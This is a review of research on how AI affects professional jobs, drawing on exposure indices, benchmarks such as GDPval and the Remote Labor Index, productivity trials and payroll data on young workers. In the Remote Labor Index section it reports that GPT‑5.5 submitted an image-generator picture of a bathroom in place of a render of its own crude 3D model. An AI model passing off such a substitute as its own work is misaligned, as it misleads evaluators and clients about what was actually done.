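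The gap partly reflects how the two figures are calculated, so it isn't the share of work that AI could do but doesn't. Observed exposure counts assistive use at half, so if people used Claude for every task in these occupations, but only for assistance, the figure would be 50 percent. It also leaves out use of other companies' models. The 94 percent depends on how occupations are weighted. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank and Javadian Sabet, 2026) gives each occupation equal weight and reports an average Eloundou score of 0.741 for the same group, whereas Massenkoff and McCrory gave more weight to occupations that employ more people.

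Anthropic's (2026) latest Economic Index report, published in June, has no newer figure for the gap, but it includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, who estimated how much of their own work AI could do entirely by itself. Their estimates were generally higher than their occupations' observed exposure and lower than the theoretical score. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. People with at least 15 years of experience put the current share about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did, and often said AI lacks judgement and knowledge of context. This fits the prediction that tacit knowledge protects experienced workers. However, people may overestimate how hard their own work is to automate, and frequent Claude users are not typical workers.

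### The most exposed occupations and workers

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent. Customer service representatives come next, followed by data entry keyers at 67 percent. Financial analysts are also among the most exposed. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards and bartenders, are in occupations with no observed exposure.

So the top of the list includes both occupations that usually require a degree and office jobs that usually don't. On average, though, exposed workers are well educated and well paid. Massenkoff and McCrory used survey data from the three months before ChatGPT's release to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who had no exposure. The exposed group earned 47 percent more and was 16 percentage points more likely to be female. Of the exposed workers, 17.4 percent had a graduate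 degree, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed.

This profile is specific to language models. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), men are overrepresented among the workers whose tasks robots can do, and these workers tend to have less education and lower pay. About 80 percent of US working time is spent on tasks that either robots or language models could do, at least in limited settings, but robots are currently cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 percent of tasks. The high cost of robots therefore protects most manual workers. Office workers lack this protection because language models are usually far cheaper to run than robots.

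### How much use is automated

The Economic Index uses Claude to sort conversations into five patterns, which *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) describes in detail. Three count as augmentation: asking Claude to check the user's work, asking it to explain something, and working with it over several rounds to refine an idea or a draft. The other two count as automation. In one, the user hands over a task with a single instruction, and in the other the user also gives brief feedback along the way.

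A conversation can count as automation without replacing anyone. A lawyer who asks Claude to translate a letter has automated that task, but may previously have left such letters unread instead of paying a translator.

Automation made up 43 percent of Claude.ai conversations in January 2025. By August its share had risen to about 50 percent, according to Anthropic's September 2025 report. The trade publication PPC Land reported that augmentation then regained a small lead, with 52 percent in November 2025 and 53 percent in February 2026. How researchers count makes a larger difference than these changes. Steele and Cruz put automation's August share at about 40 percent, probably because they included conversations that fit none of the five patterns.

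Businesses automate more, with automation making up 77 percent of API use in the September 2025 report. That share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified, so it may not mean that businesses were delegating less.

The steady share on Claude.ai also leaves out work that has moved elsewhere. Anthropic's March 2026 report describes coding tasks moving from assistive use on the website to more automated use through the API. The June report has no new overall split, but it compares ordinary chats with Claude Code, an agent that can carry out long tasks by itself. People writing a blog post or article in a chat typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while those using Claude Code typically gave it a single prompt. If people keep moving their most automatable work to agents, the website's conversations could look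 as collaborative as ever while total automation grows.

### Disagreements about professionals

Older and newer indices differ on which workers are most at risk. Frey and Osborne, who gave accountants a 94 percent chance of automation, classified 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then extended the results to 702 occupations using nine measures of social skill, creativity and dexterity. A 2018 index by Brynjolfsson and colleagues treated high-stakes tasks as less suitable for machine learning, which lowers the scores of doctors and lawyers. Steele and Cruz found that in the indices published since 2020, exposure rises with pay and with the complexity of the work.

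One of these newer indices, by Felten and colleagues (2021), rates abilities instead of tasks. As Steele and Cruz describe it, the researchers surveyed about 2,000 people on whether each of ten AI applications, such as translation or image recognition, could be used for 52 human abilities. They then scored each occupation by how important those abilities are to it. The scores are relative, with an average of zero, so they can rank occupations but don't measure what share of the work AI could do. Professional work relies heavily on abilities such as reading comprehension, and the method can't easily distinguish using them at a desk from using them at a patient's bedside.

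Microsoft's score instead uses about 200,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant from September 2024. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) found that Copilot's users resemble the US workforce more closely than Claude's do. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business ones, but only 3.4 percent of US employment. Microsoft's score is therefore less tilted towards programmers. But like any score built from one general assistant, it misses professionals who use specialised products, including many lawyers.

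The disagreements are largest for particular professions. Mouchel and colleagues had seven AI models re-rate the O*NET tasks, assuming a 2026 agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. Each model had to divide a task into steps and base its rating on the longest step. The researchers then adjusted the combined ratings to better fit observed Claude use.

| Occupation | Eloundou score | 2026 score |
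|---|---|---|
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |

Legal occupations as a group rose from 0.49 to 0.60, while healthcare practitioners fell. The fall makes sense if doctors spend most of their time examining and talking to patients, but the paediatricians' score of 0.05 probably understates how much AI can help them. Under the new rules, a task can score zero even if AI writes all of the notes, as long as the examination takes longer than the notes. The adjusted index gave no exposure to almost a quarter of the tasks with substantial use in the Claude data. About half of its weight came from a single model, the most cautious of the seven.

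Scores can change depending on which model does the rating. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), an index of how easily AI could learn tasks through trial-and-error training, used three models to rate nearly 18,000 tasks. The models ruled out similar shares of tasks as infeasible, but for the remaining tasks, one model's scores averaged 59.6 and the other two models' averaged about 52. A small difference between two professions in an index like this therefore means little, especially if the scores come from different raters.

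Yin and Ogut also tested whether programmers and other professionals rank highly because they use Claude so much. They weighted a usage-based score by each occupation's employment. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers then replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries at the top. This weighting almost automatically favours large occupations, so the new ranking is poor evidence that AI can do more of a cashier's work than an actuary's. But the original ranking is biased the other way, because tasks common among Claude's users more easily reach the minimum of 100 uses.

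### Old ratings, one company's data and missing causes

The Eloundou ratings assume a language model from early 2023 that could read at most 2,000 words at a time and had no information about recent events. Current systems can read far longer documents, search the web and work for hours without help. Many tasks that scored 0.5 would now score 1, and some that scored 0 would score higher.

Observed exposure has the same problem despite its newer usage data. It excludes any task that the 2023 raters scored 0, however much people now use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) argues that such a hybrid score can't be independent evidence of adoption, because it is partly based on theoretical exposure. As AI improves, the old ratings will exclude more and more real use unless someone updates them.

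Matching conversations to occupations introduces further errors. Anthropic sees what someone asked Claude to do, but usually not that person's job. Yin and Ogut cite research on ChatGPT that assigned more than 15 percent of conversations to a generic task of editing documents, though only 1.6 percent of workers are in occupations whose task lists include that task. A lawyer revising a contract could therefore raise the measured exposure of editors rather than lawyers.

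Such errors can change the results of employment studies. Yin and Ogut ran the same regression several times, changing only the Claude data behind the exposure score. With the earliest Claude.ai data, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points, compared with 0.22 points with the latest data. When they used Claude's business traffic to build a combined score, the estimate was positive but not statistically significant.

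Even a perfectly accurate exposure score would leave out most of what determines whether jobs disappear. It would omit the elasticity of demand, so two occupations could score the same even if lower prices would greatly increase demand for only one of them. It would also omit legal requirements. AI may prepare a drug refill in seconds, but a pharmacy still needs authorisation from someone with the right licence. Observed exposure leaves out reliability too, because it counts a use whether or not the answer was correct. If an associate has to check every citation in an AI-written brief, the time saved may be much less than half.

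An average also does not show how exposure is spread across a job. Suppose AI assists with every task in one occupation, while in another it fully automates tasks that take up half of workers' time and does nothing else. Both have an observed exposure of 0.5. In the O-ring model, workers in the second occupation can become more valuable by concentrating on the remaining tasks, while those in the first still have all of their tasks to do. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge this difficulty and use the average for simplicity. The research organisation Equitable Growth notes that studies based on exposure scores have found positive, negative and neutral effects of AI on the labour market, and this difficulty may be one reason why.

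## Trials and tests of AI on professional work

Exposure scores don't measure whether AI's work is good enough to use. Researchers have tested this in two ways. In one, AI does a professional task alone and people compare the result with a professional's. In the other, researchers compare the output of workers who get an AI tool with the output of workers who don't.

### GDPval: single tasks from 44 occupations

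OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of AI working alone. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US economic output. Within each sector, it includes the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, such as lawyers, accountants and software developers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other deliverable that the professional produced. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

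The full set has 1,320 tasks, and experts graded AI's work on 220 of them. A grader from the task's occupation reads the request and ranks the deliverables without knowing which one a person made. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which its deliverable beats or ties with the professional's. Because ties count in full, a model as good as the professionals would score above 50 percent. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, it would score 55 percent. The verdicts are also noisy, since human graders agreed only 71 percent of the time.

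Of the seven models in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6 percent. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* updated the comparison and reported that GPT‑5.5 won or tied 84.9 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3 percent. Newer models are harder to compare on GDPval. OpenAI's September announcement of a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists results on dozens of tests but not on this one.

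Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, still uses the GDPval tasks, but it compares models with each other instead of with professionals, and an AI model does the judging. Its ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 45-point lead means winning about 56 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points. Newer models aren't always better at these tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT‑6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. Astra took about half as many steps per task, so it may have scored lower because it did less work on each task. On a different test, made up of multi-week projects with thousands of files, Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol.

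Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time an expert could save by letting AI try a task first, checking the result and redoing the work if necessary. Suppose checking takes one hour, the whole task takes seven, and every win or tie is good enough to use. At Claude Opus 4.1's score, the expert would spend 1 + 0.524 × 7, or about 4.7 hours per task on average. At GPT‑5.5's score, this falls to 2.1 hours, 70 percent less than the task takes without AI. The firm still needs someone who can tell a good deliverable from a bad one.

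GDPval omits tasks that involve extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software, personal data or communication between people. Its requests also include all the necessary context, and models did worse when the researchers removed some of it. The test therefore leaves out much of what, in theory, protects senior staff, which makes it a better guide to a law firm associate's work than to a partner's.

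### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents entire projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The index contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis, game development and video animation, according to Epoch AI. The median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200, according to Scale AI, which developed the index with the non-profit Center for AI Safety.

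An AI agent receives the client's brief and input files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's version. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's, with no partial credit.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent, or six of 240 projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT‑5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some reports give 16.1 percent for Fable 5, an earlier figure based on 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have since released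 stronger models, so the best rate today is probably higher.

Better models explain only part of the rise. In the newer tests, a second agent criticises the first one's work until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. The limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. If every Fable 5 project had reached that limit, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 in AI use, while the freelancers' projects were worth about $600 on average. Someone would also have to sort the good work from the bad. On these figures, a client who didn't know in advance which projects AI could handle might find it cheaper to hire the freelancer.

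AI can't yet do this sorting reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The AI judge then gave GPT‑5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, almost three times the score from human judges. In one architecture project, GPT‑5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a picture of its own, much cruder 3D model. Only a judge who opened the 3D file would notice the substitution. Employers face the same problem, because checking this sort of work takes some of the skill needed to do it.

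### Why GPT‑5.5 scored 85 percent on one test and 6 percent on the other

The length of the work explains little of the gap. GDPval tasks take people seven hours on average, not far below the index's median of 11.5 hours. The Center for AI Safety also found that, within the index, success rates were no lower on projects that took people longer.

The kind of work matters more. GDPval's deliverables are mostly office files, while many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, video or audio and require specialised software that agents still use poorly. A complete project also has more ways to fail. Suppose it has ten parts, and AI does each one acceptably 85 percent of the time, independently of the others. All ten will be acceptable in only 20 percent of projects (0.85¹⁰). The O-ring model's logic applies here to AI's own work, because one bad part can spoil the whole project. For example,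 a client can't use a well-animated video if the sound is out of sync.

Other tests give different numbers. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on tasks from their own research organisation, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The best models scored 65 percent on average in October 2026. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested AI on specialist work in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and the best model scored 12 percent. Scores depend so much on the choice of tasks and the passing standard that none of them measures the share of professional work AI can do. The trend on a single test is more informative, and scores on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply.

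Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests and concluded that even a perfect score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained. They still expect higher scores to go along with real usefulness, and there is some evidence for this. OpenAI's economists compared 19 kinds of business department and found that departments tended to turn to the most advanced models faster when GPT‑5.6 had made larger gains on their tasks in GDPval. The correlation was only 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), so differences in test gains account for about 12% of the variation in how quickly use grew.

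### Doctors and simulated patients

King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed up to 85 percent of unusually difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A group of 21 generalist doctors got 19.9 percent right. But the doctors had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack noted in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, so the comparison was hardly fair.

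The AI's score comes from 304 cases set up as interactive exercises, and the restrictions on the doctors don't affect it. King and Nori also reported that MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis at lower cost than the doctors.

In an exercise like this, nobody has to examine a patient or work out what the patient hasn't mentioned. A generalist who suspected a rare disease would normally refer the patient to a specialist, so these cases are a harsh test of generalists. The study is still strong evidence that AI can do one of the most expert tasks in the occupation. In Autor and Thompson's model, automating such a task would let people with less training do the rest of the job, if licensing rules allowed it. But diagnosis is only part of a doctor's work, and employment of radiologists kept growing after AI became able to read scans.

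### Support agents and consultants

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, reports the best-known trial of workers using AI. A software company gave its customer support agents an AI tool that suggested replies during text chats. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with those who didn't yet. This staggered design relies on the assumption of parallel trends, as any difference-in-differences study does.

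Across 5,172 agents, the tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained about 30 percent. The best and most experienced got only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

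The tool was trained on past chats, including those of the best agents, so its suggestions gave beginners some of what those agents knew. During outages, agents who had been using the tool still did better than before they got it. They had apparently learned from it, which supports the idea that AI could take over part of the training that seniors provide.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) tested 758 highly educated workers, all consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned them to use OpenAI's GPT‑4, GPT‑4 with brief training, or no AI. On 18 tasks in developing a new shoe, consultants with AI completed 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40 percent higher. Those who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier task improved by 43 percent, and those in the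 top half by 17 percent.

These gains bring the two groups much closer together. If a weaker consultant would score 4 without AI and a stronger one 6, they would score 5.7 and 7.0 with it. The stronger consultant's lead would fall from 50 percent to 23 percent, much as the commoditisation model predicts for standardised work.

The researchers also included a business problem they expected GPT‑4 to get wrong. The correct answer depended on details in interview notes that contradicted a first reading of the data. Consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those without it, because many trusted a persuasive but wrong answer. Current models would probably solve that problem, but the risk of trusting AI on work just beyond its abilities remains.

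### Experienced software developers

In both of those trials, the people who knew least gained most. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, studied experienced workers instead. Its first trial, in early 2025, recruited 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster.

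METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for the original developers and 4 percent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, so either group might have seen no gain.

METR thinks the true effect was larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the trial was missing the tasks where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

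In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's data to estimate a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers kept some tasks out of the experiment. If AI would have shortened those tasks even more, including them would have raised the average speedup.

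Developers and other technical workers report much larger gains. In a May 2026 survey by METR, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. There is good reason to distrust this number, because developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had helped them. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Still, METR's trials and its conversations with developers both suggest an improvement since early 2025. Experienced developers probably now benefit from AI, but nobody has measured the gain well.

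### Why novices can gain most and still lose work first

Payroll studies find that employment has fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. This can happen even if AI helps novices most, because a tool that raises each novice's output also reduces the number of novices needed for a given amount of work.

Suppose a support centre has to solve 500 problems an hour. Its 100 experienced agents solve three each and its 100 novices two each. An AI tool raises the novices' output by 30 percent, to 2.6, but doesn't change the experienced agents' output. If the number of problems stays the same, the centre now needs only 77 novices, 23 fewer than before. It may be able to cut those jobs without dismissing anyone, by not replacing novices who leave.

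This doesn't fully explain why novices would be the ones to go. They now cost less per problem solved, so the centre could just as well keep them all and let some of the better-paid experienced agents leave. Novices would lose out only if something else about AI, or about how firms organise work, made them less worth keeping.

AI may stop assisting novices and start doing their work. The tool in the support trial only suggested replies, so each chat still needed a person. An agent that handles simple chats on its own removes the work that novices usually start with and leaves the difficult cases to experienced staff. In the GDPval example, too, the work left for people was checking, which a beginner may not be able to do.

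In professional firms, senior staff often use junior staff's work in their own. AI may let an associate write a draft in half the time, but the partner may be able to get a usable draft directly from AI. A trial that compares associates with and without AI would show a large benefit for associates. To assess the effect on their jobs, a trial would need to compare partners who have an associate with partners who have only AI.

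Evidence from freelancing suggests that experienced workers can lose some of their advantage as well. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Siddiq and Zhang, who followed 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. In the job categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7 percent after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings became about 8 percent less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem to have become less willing to pay for a record of good work. Salaried professionals may keep more of their advantage, because freelancers sell separate projects and rarely train juniors or take responsibility for a department.

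### Effects outside the trials

A trial compares workers while most of the firm and its market stay the same. When support agents solve 15 percent more problems an hour, the company could handle the same number of problems with 13 percent fewer agents, or it could offer support to more customers. The trial can't show which option the company will choose, and the decision may come years later.

A trial inside one firm, such as the one at Boston Consulting Group, also can't measure how AI affects prices or how much more advice clients would buy if fees fell. Giving some consultants GPT‑4 for an afternoon didn't lower the fees clients paid. Once every consultancy has similar tools, clients can ask for lower fees, and the effect on employment then depends on how much more advice they buy.

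Mistakes also have minor consequences in a trial. A consultant who accepted a wrong answer from GPT‑4 got a lower mark, and a wrong diagnosis in Microsoft's study harmed nobody. In practice, a firm or hospital may keep people on mainly to check AI's work and take responsibility for it, even where AI is more accurate on average.

Reorganisation of work may be the hardest effect to measure, and it has already begun to undermine the trials. Some of METR's developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could no longer say how long a single task took. Others had started choosing different tasks to suit AI's strengths. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable for measuring how much AI speeds up developers.

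## Payroll records: young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records show how many people firms employ as AI spreads, which trials can't. In the best-known study of these records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen calculate that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent lower in June 2026 than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Other economists attribute much of the gap to interest rates, remote work or a weak market for graduates in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

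### The ADP data

ADP runs payroll for US firms that employ over 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues limit their sample to firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a firm joining or leaving ADP isn't mistaken for hiring or firing. This leaves between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. A smaller set of firms, with records since January 2018, covers the period before the pandemic.

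The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by their Eloundou scores.

| Exposure group | Examples |
|---|---|
| 1 (least exposed) | Cleaners, home health aides, plumbers |
| 2 | Cashiers, electricians, nursing assistants |
| 3 | Registered nurses, secondary school teachers, truck drivers |
| 4 | Lawyers, family doctors, financial analysts |
| 5 (most exposed) | Accountants, software developers, customer service representatives |

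The sample overrepresents large firms, manufacturing and exposed occupations relative to the US economy. It also includes only firms that survived, and their total employment grew by 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 3.1 percent for national payrolls.

Job titles are missing for about 30 percent of workers, and the researchers filled many of the gaps from each worker's earlier or later records. Employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell either way, by 12 percent with the gaps filled and by 8 percent without.

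### How the 19 percent arises

Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed occupation groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was about 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had also grown by 10 percent (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations therefore fell by 11 percent. The 19 percent figure is a shortfall relative to other occupations, so it also depends on growth there and can count the same person twice. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others. If ten of the next cohort become nurses instead of accountants, the totals become 90 and 110. The shortfall is then 18 percent, even though nobody is out of work.

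Something like this may explain part of the gap, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9 percent. But young workers did fall behind older ones, whose employment grew in every age group, by as much as 11 percent for people aged 35 to 40.

Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations, much as it did in the others. If customers had simply wanted less software or fewer audits, experienced developers and accountants should have fared worse too. Any explanation of the gap therefore has to account for age as well as occupation.

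In a simple comparison without adjustments, the gap grew by four percentage points in eleven months, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent. Headlines about the paper's successive versions can make the growth seem faster. The first version, in August 2025, reported a 13 percent relative decline. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) raised this to 16 percent in November 2025. Both figures came from a regression that adjusted for changes affecting a whole firm, so they are not directly comparable with the 19 percent.

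### Fewer hires, but no more departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire when a worker appeared on a firm's payroll and a separation when one disappeared from it. Hiring and separation rates have both fallen since 2022 across ages and exposure groups. For young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, and the difference between the two groups is in hiring.

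Almost everyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 was between 18 and 22 when ChatGPT came out, so the study mostly compares two different groups of people. As the young workers of 2022 got older, fewer new ones took their places, though firms didn't lose the original workers at an unusual rate. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) also found that junior employment fell in firms adopting generative AI, relative to other firms.

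If entry cohorts stay small, the gap should gradually move into older age groups, and there are early signs of this. In the firms with records since 2021, employment of workers aged 26 to 30 grew 7 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. In the smaller set of firms with records since 2018, the difference was 5 points and not statistically significant.

AI may still have led to layoffs at particular firms, even though the data show no extra departures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates. But young people who never get a first job don't appear in layoff figures, so those figures would miss most of the decline in the ADP data.

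### Automating and complementary use

If AI caused the gap, the gap should be largest where people use AI to replace work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which separates automation from augmentation, or "complementary" use, as they call it. They related each occupation's change in employment jointly to its automation, its augmentation and its overall use of Claude.

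Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher in automation. Neither augmentation nor overall use had a statistically significant effect for this group. The association with automation shrank steadily with age, to under 1 point for workers over 40. Among workers aged 41 to 49, employment grew 2.4 points more in occupations one standard deviation higher in augmentation. The regression gave similar results with newer Claude data, but simple charts of employment by level of augmentation were less consistent than before.

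Interest rates and the pandemic explain this pattern less easily than they explain the basic gap, but the pattern still doesn't show that AI caused the decline. Accountants and receptionists are among the largest occupations with high automation scores, and both do a lot of standardised work that firms could also move abroad or hand to ordinary software. People may ask Claude to take over the same tasks that were already easiest to do without a young employee.

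The gap also varies by state. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell by about 19 percent in the states that use Claude most relative to their workforce, and it fell least in the states with the lowest use. But the states with heavy use probably also have large technology industries, so hiring there may have slumped more for other reasons.

### Flat pay

In the ADP data, base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, for both young and older workers, even though one might expect employers who want fewer young workers to pay them less.

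Since average pay can rise just because a firm stops hiring juniors, the researchers also looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, real pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Starting pay for young new hires was not clearly related to exposure.

Pay may adjust slowly, since employers rarely cut salaries. Automation may also have opposing effects on pay, since in Autor and Thompson's model, removing inexpert tasks raises pay and removing expert ones lowers it. The ADP records also leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which make up much of total pay in some of the most exposed jobs. If an investment bank halved its analysts' bonuses, for example, the ADP figures would not change.

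### A test of codified knowledge

Theory predicts that AI replaces codified knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, read ADP's descriptions of 7,514 job titles. The model gave each job two separate ratings from 1 to 10, one for how much it relies on codified knowledge and one for tacit knowledge. The researchers then averaged these ratings by occupation.

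Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. Both results fit the theory, but the researchers had already labelled subjects such as law, medicine and programming as codified, and skills such as negotiation and leadership as tacit, in their instructions to the model that produced the ratings. The ratings therefore partly reflect the researchers' view of what counts as codified or tacit.

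The result for young workers also loses statistical significance once the researchers account for how many graduates work in each occupation, while the result for experienced workers remains significant. The loss isn't surprising, since most people acquire codified knowledge through formal education.

### Adding controls to the estimate

To test other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared exposed occupations with less exposed ones that were similar in some other respect, such as how easily people can do the work from home. If the gap shrinks when they do this, the other characteristic may be part of the explanation. The table gives the difference in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds between the most and least exposed of the five groups, in percentage points. (The 19 percent figure instead compares the top two groups with the bottom three.)

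| Characteristic controlled for | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Only the control for the share of graduates changes the estimates much. With it, the estimate for the 2018 firms is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the estimate for the 2021 firms isn't significant. Neither estimate in the last row is significant. But these results depend on how well the controls are measured, and critics of the study have used different measures and data.

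### Interest rates and the fall in job postings

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the decline began too early for AI to have caused it. They examined more than 238 million US job postings and found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, and fell sharply over the rest of the year.

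Their doubts about timing extend into 2023. Almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only released the interface for building ChatGPT into other software that March, and its version for large companies came out in August. Employers across the country are unlikely to have redesigned their junior jobs around AI by June.

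A general hiring freeze can also look like a cut aimed at young workers. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it hires and dismisses nobody for a year, it ends the year with no 22-year-olds, so the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter. Every older group stays the same size because the workers who age into it replace those who age out. They found that postings for junior and senior positions in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, as one would expect from a general freeze.

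Job postings analysed on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, also showed little sign of a distinct AI-driven fall in demand for labour. Researchers writing in ProMarket reached a similar conclusion about total vacancies in Sweden, where interest rates started to rise seven months before ChatGPT's release. But a fall in total vacancies and a gap between young workers in different occupations can have different causes.

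Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept growing after interest rates had stabilised and then fallen. They also find it among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that require no degree, where people can start before 22 and a hiring freeze should contribute less to a gap between exposed and other jobs. Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes their estimate.

That last reply is weaker than it looks, because its measure of sensitivity comes from changes in interest rates before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. Construction is very sensitive by this measure, so AI-exposed jobs come out as less sensitive than average. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider information, finance and professional services especially sensitive to the cost of capital. These industries employ about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed occupations and under 2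 percent of those in the least exposed. Nobody has a good measure of how the 2022 rise in interest rates affected young office workers.

Job postings can be a poor guide to how many people have jobs. In early 2020, postings fell more in exposed occupations than in others, which Iscenko and Curto Millet take as evidence that exposed occupations are sensitive to any downturn. But in the ADP data, young workers' employment that year held up much better in exposed occupations than in others.

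A stricter test compares exposed and unexposed workers inside the same firm in the same month, so a hiring freeze that affects everyone at the firm doesn't skew the comparison. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that with this adjustment the decline became significant only in 2024. They accepted that other causes explained at least part of the earlier declines. A start in 2024 makes AI a more plausible cause, because firms had had more time to adopt it, but it also means AI can't explain the whole gap.

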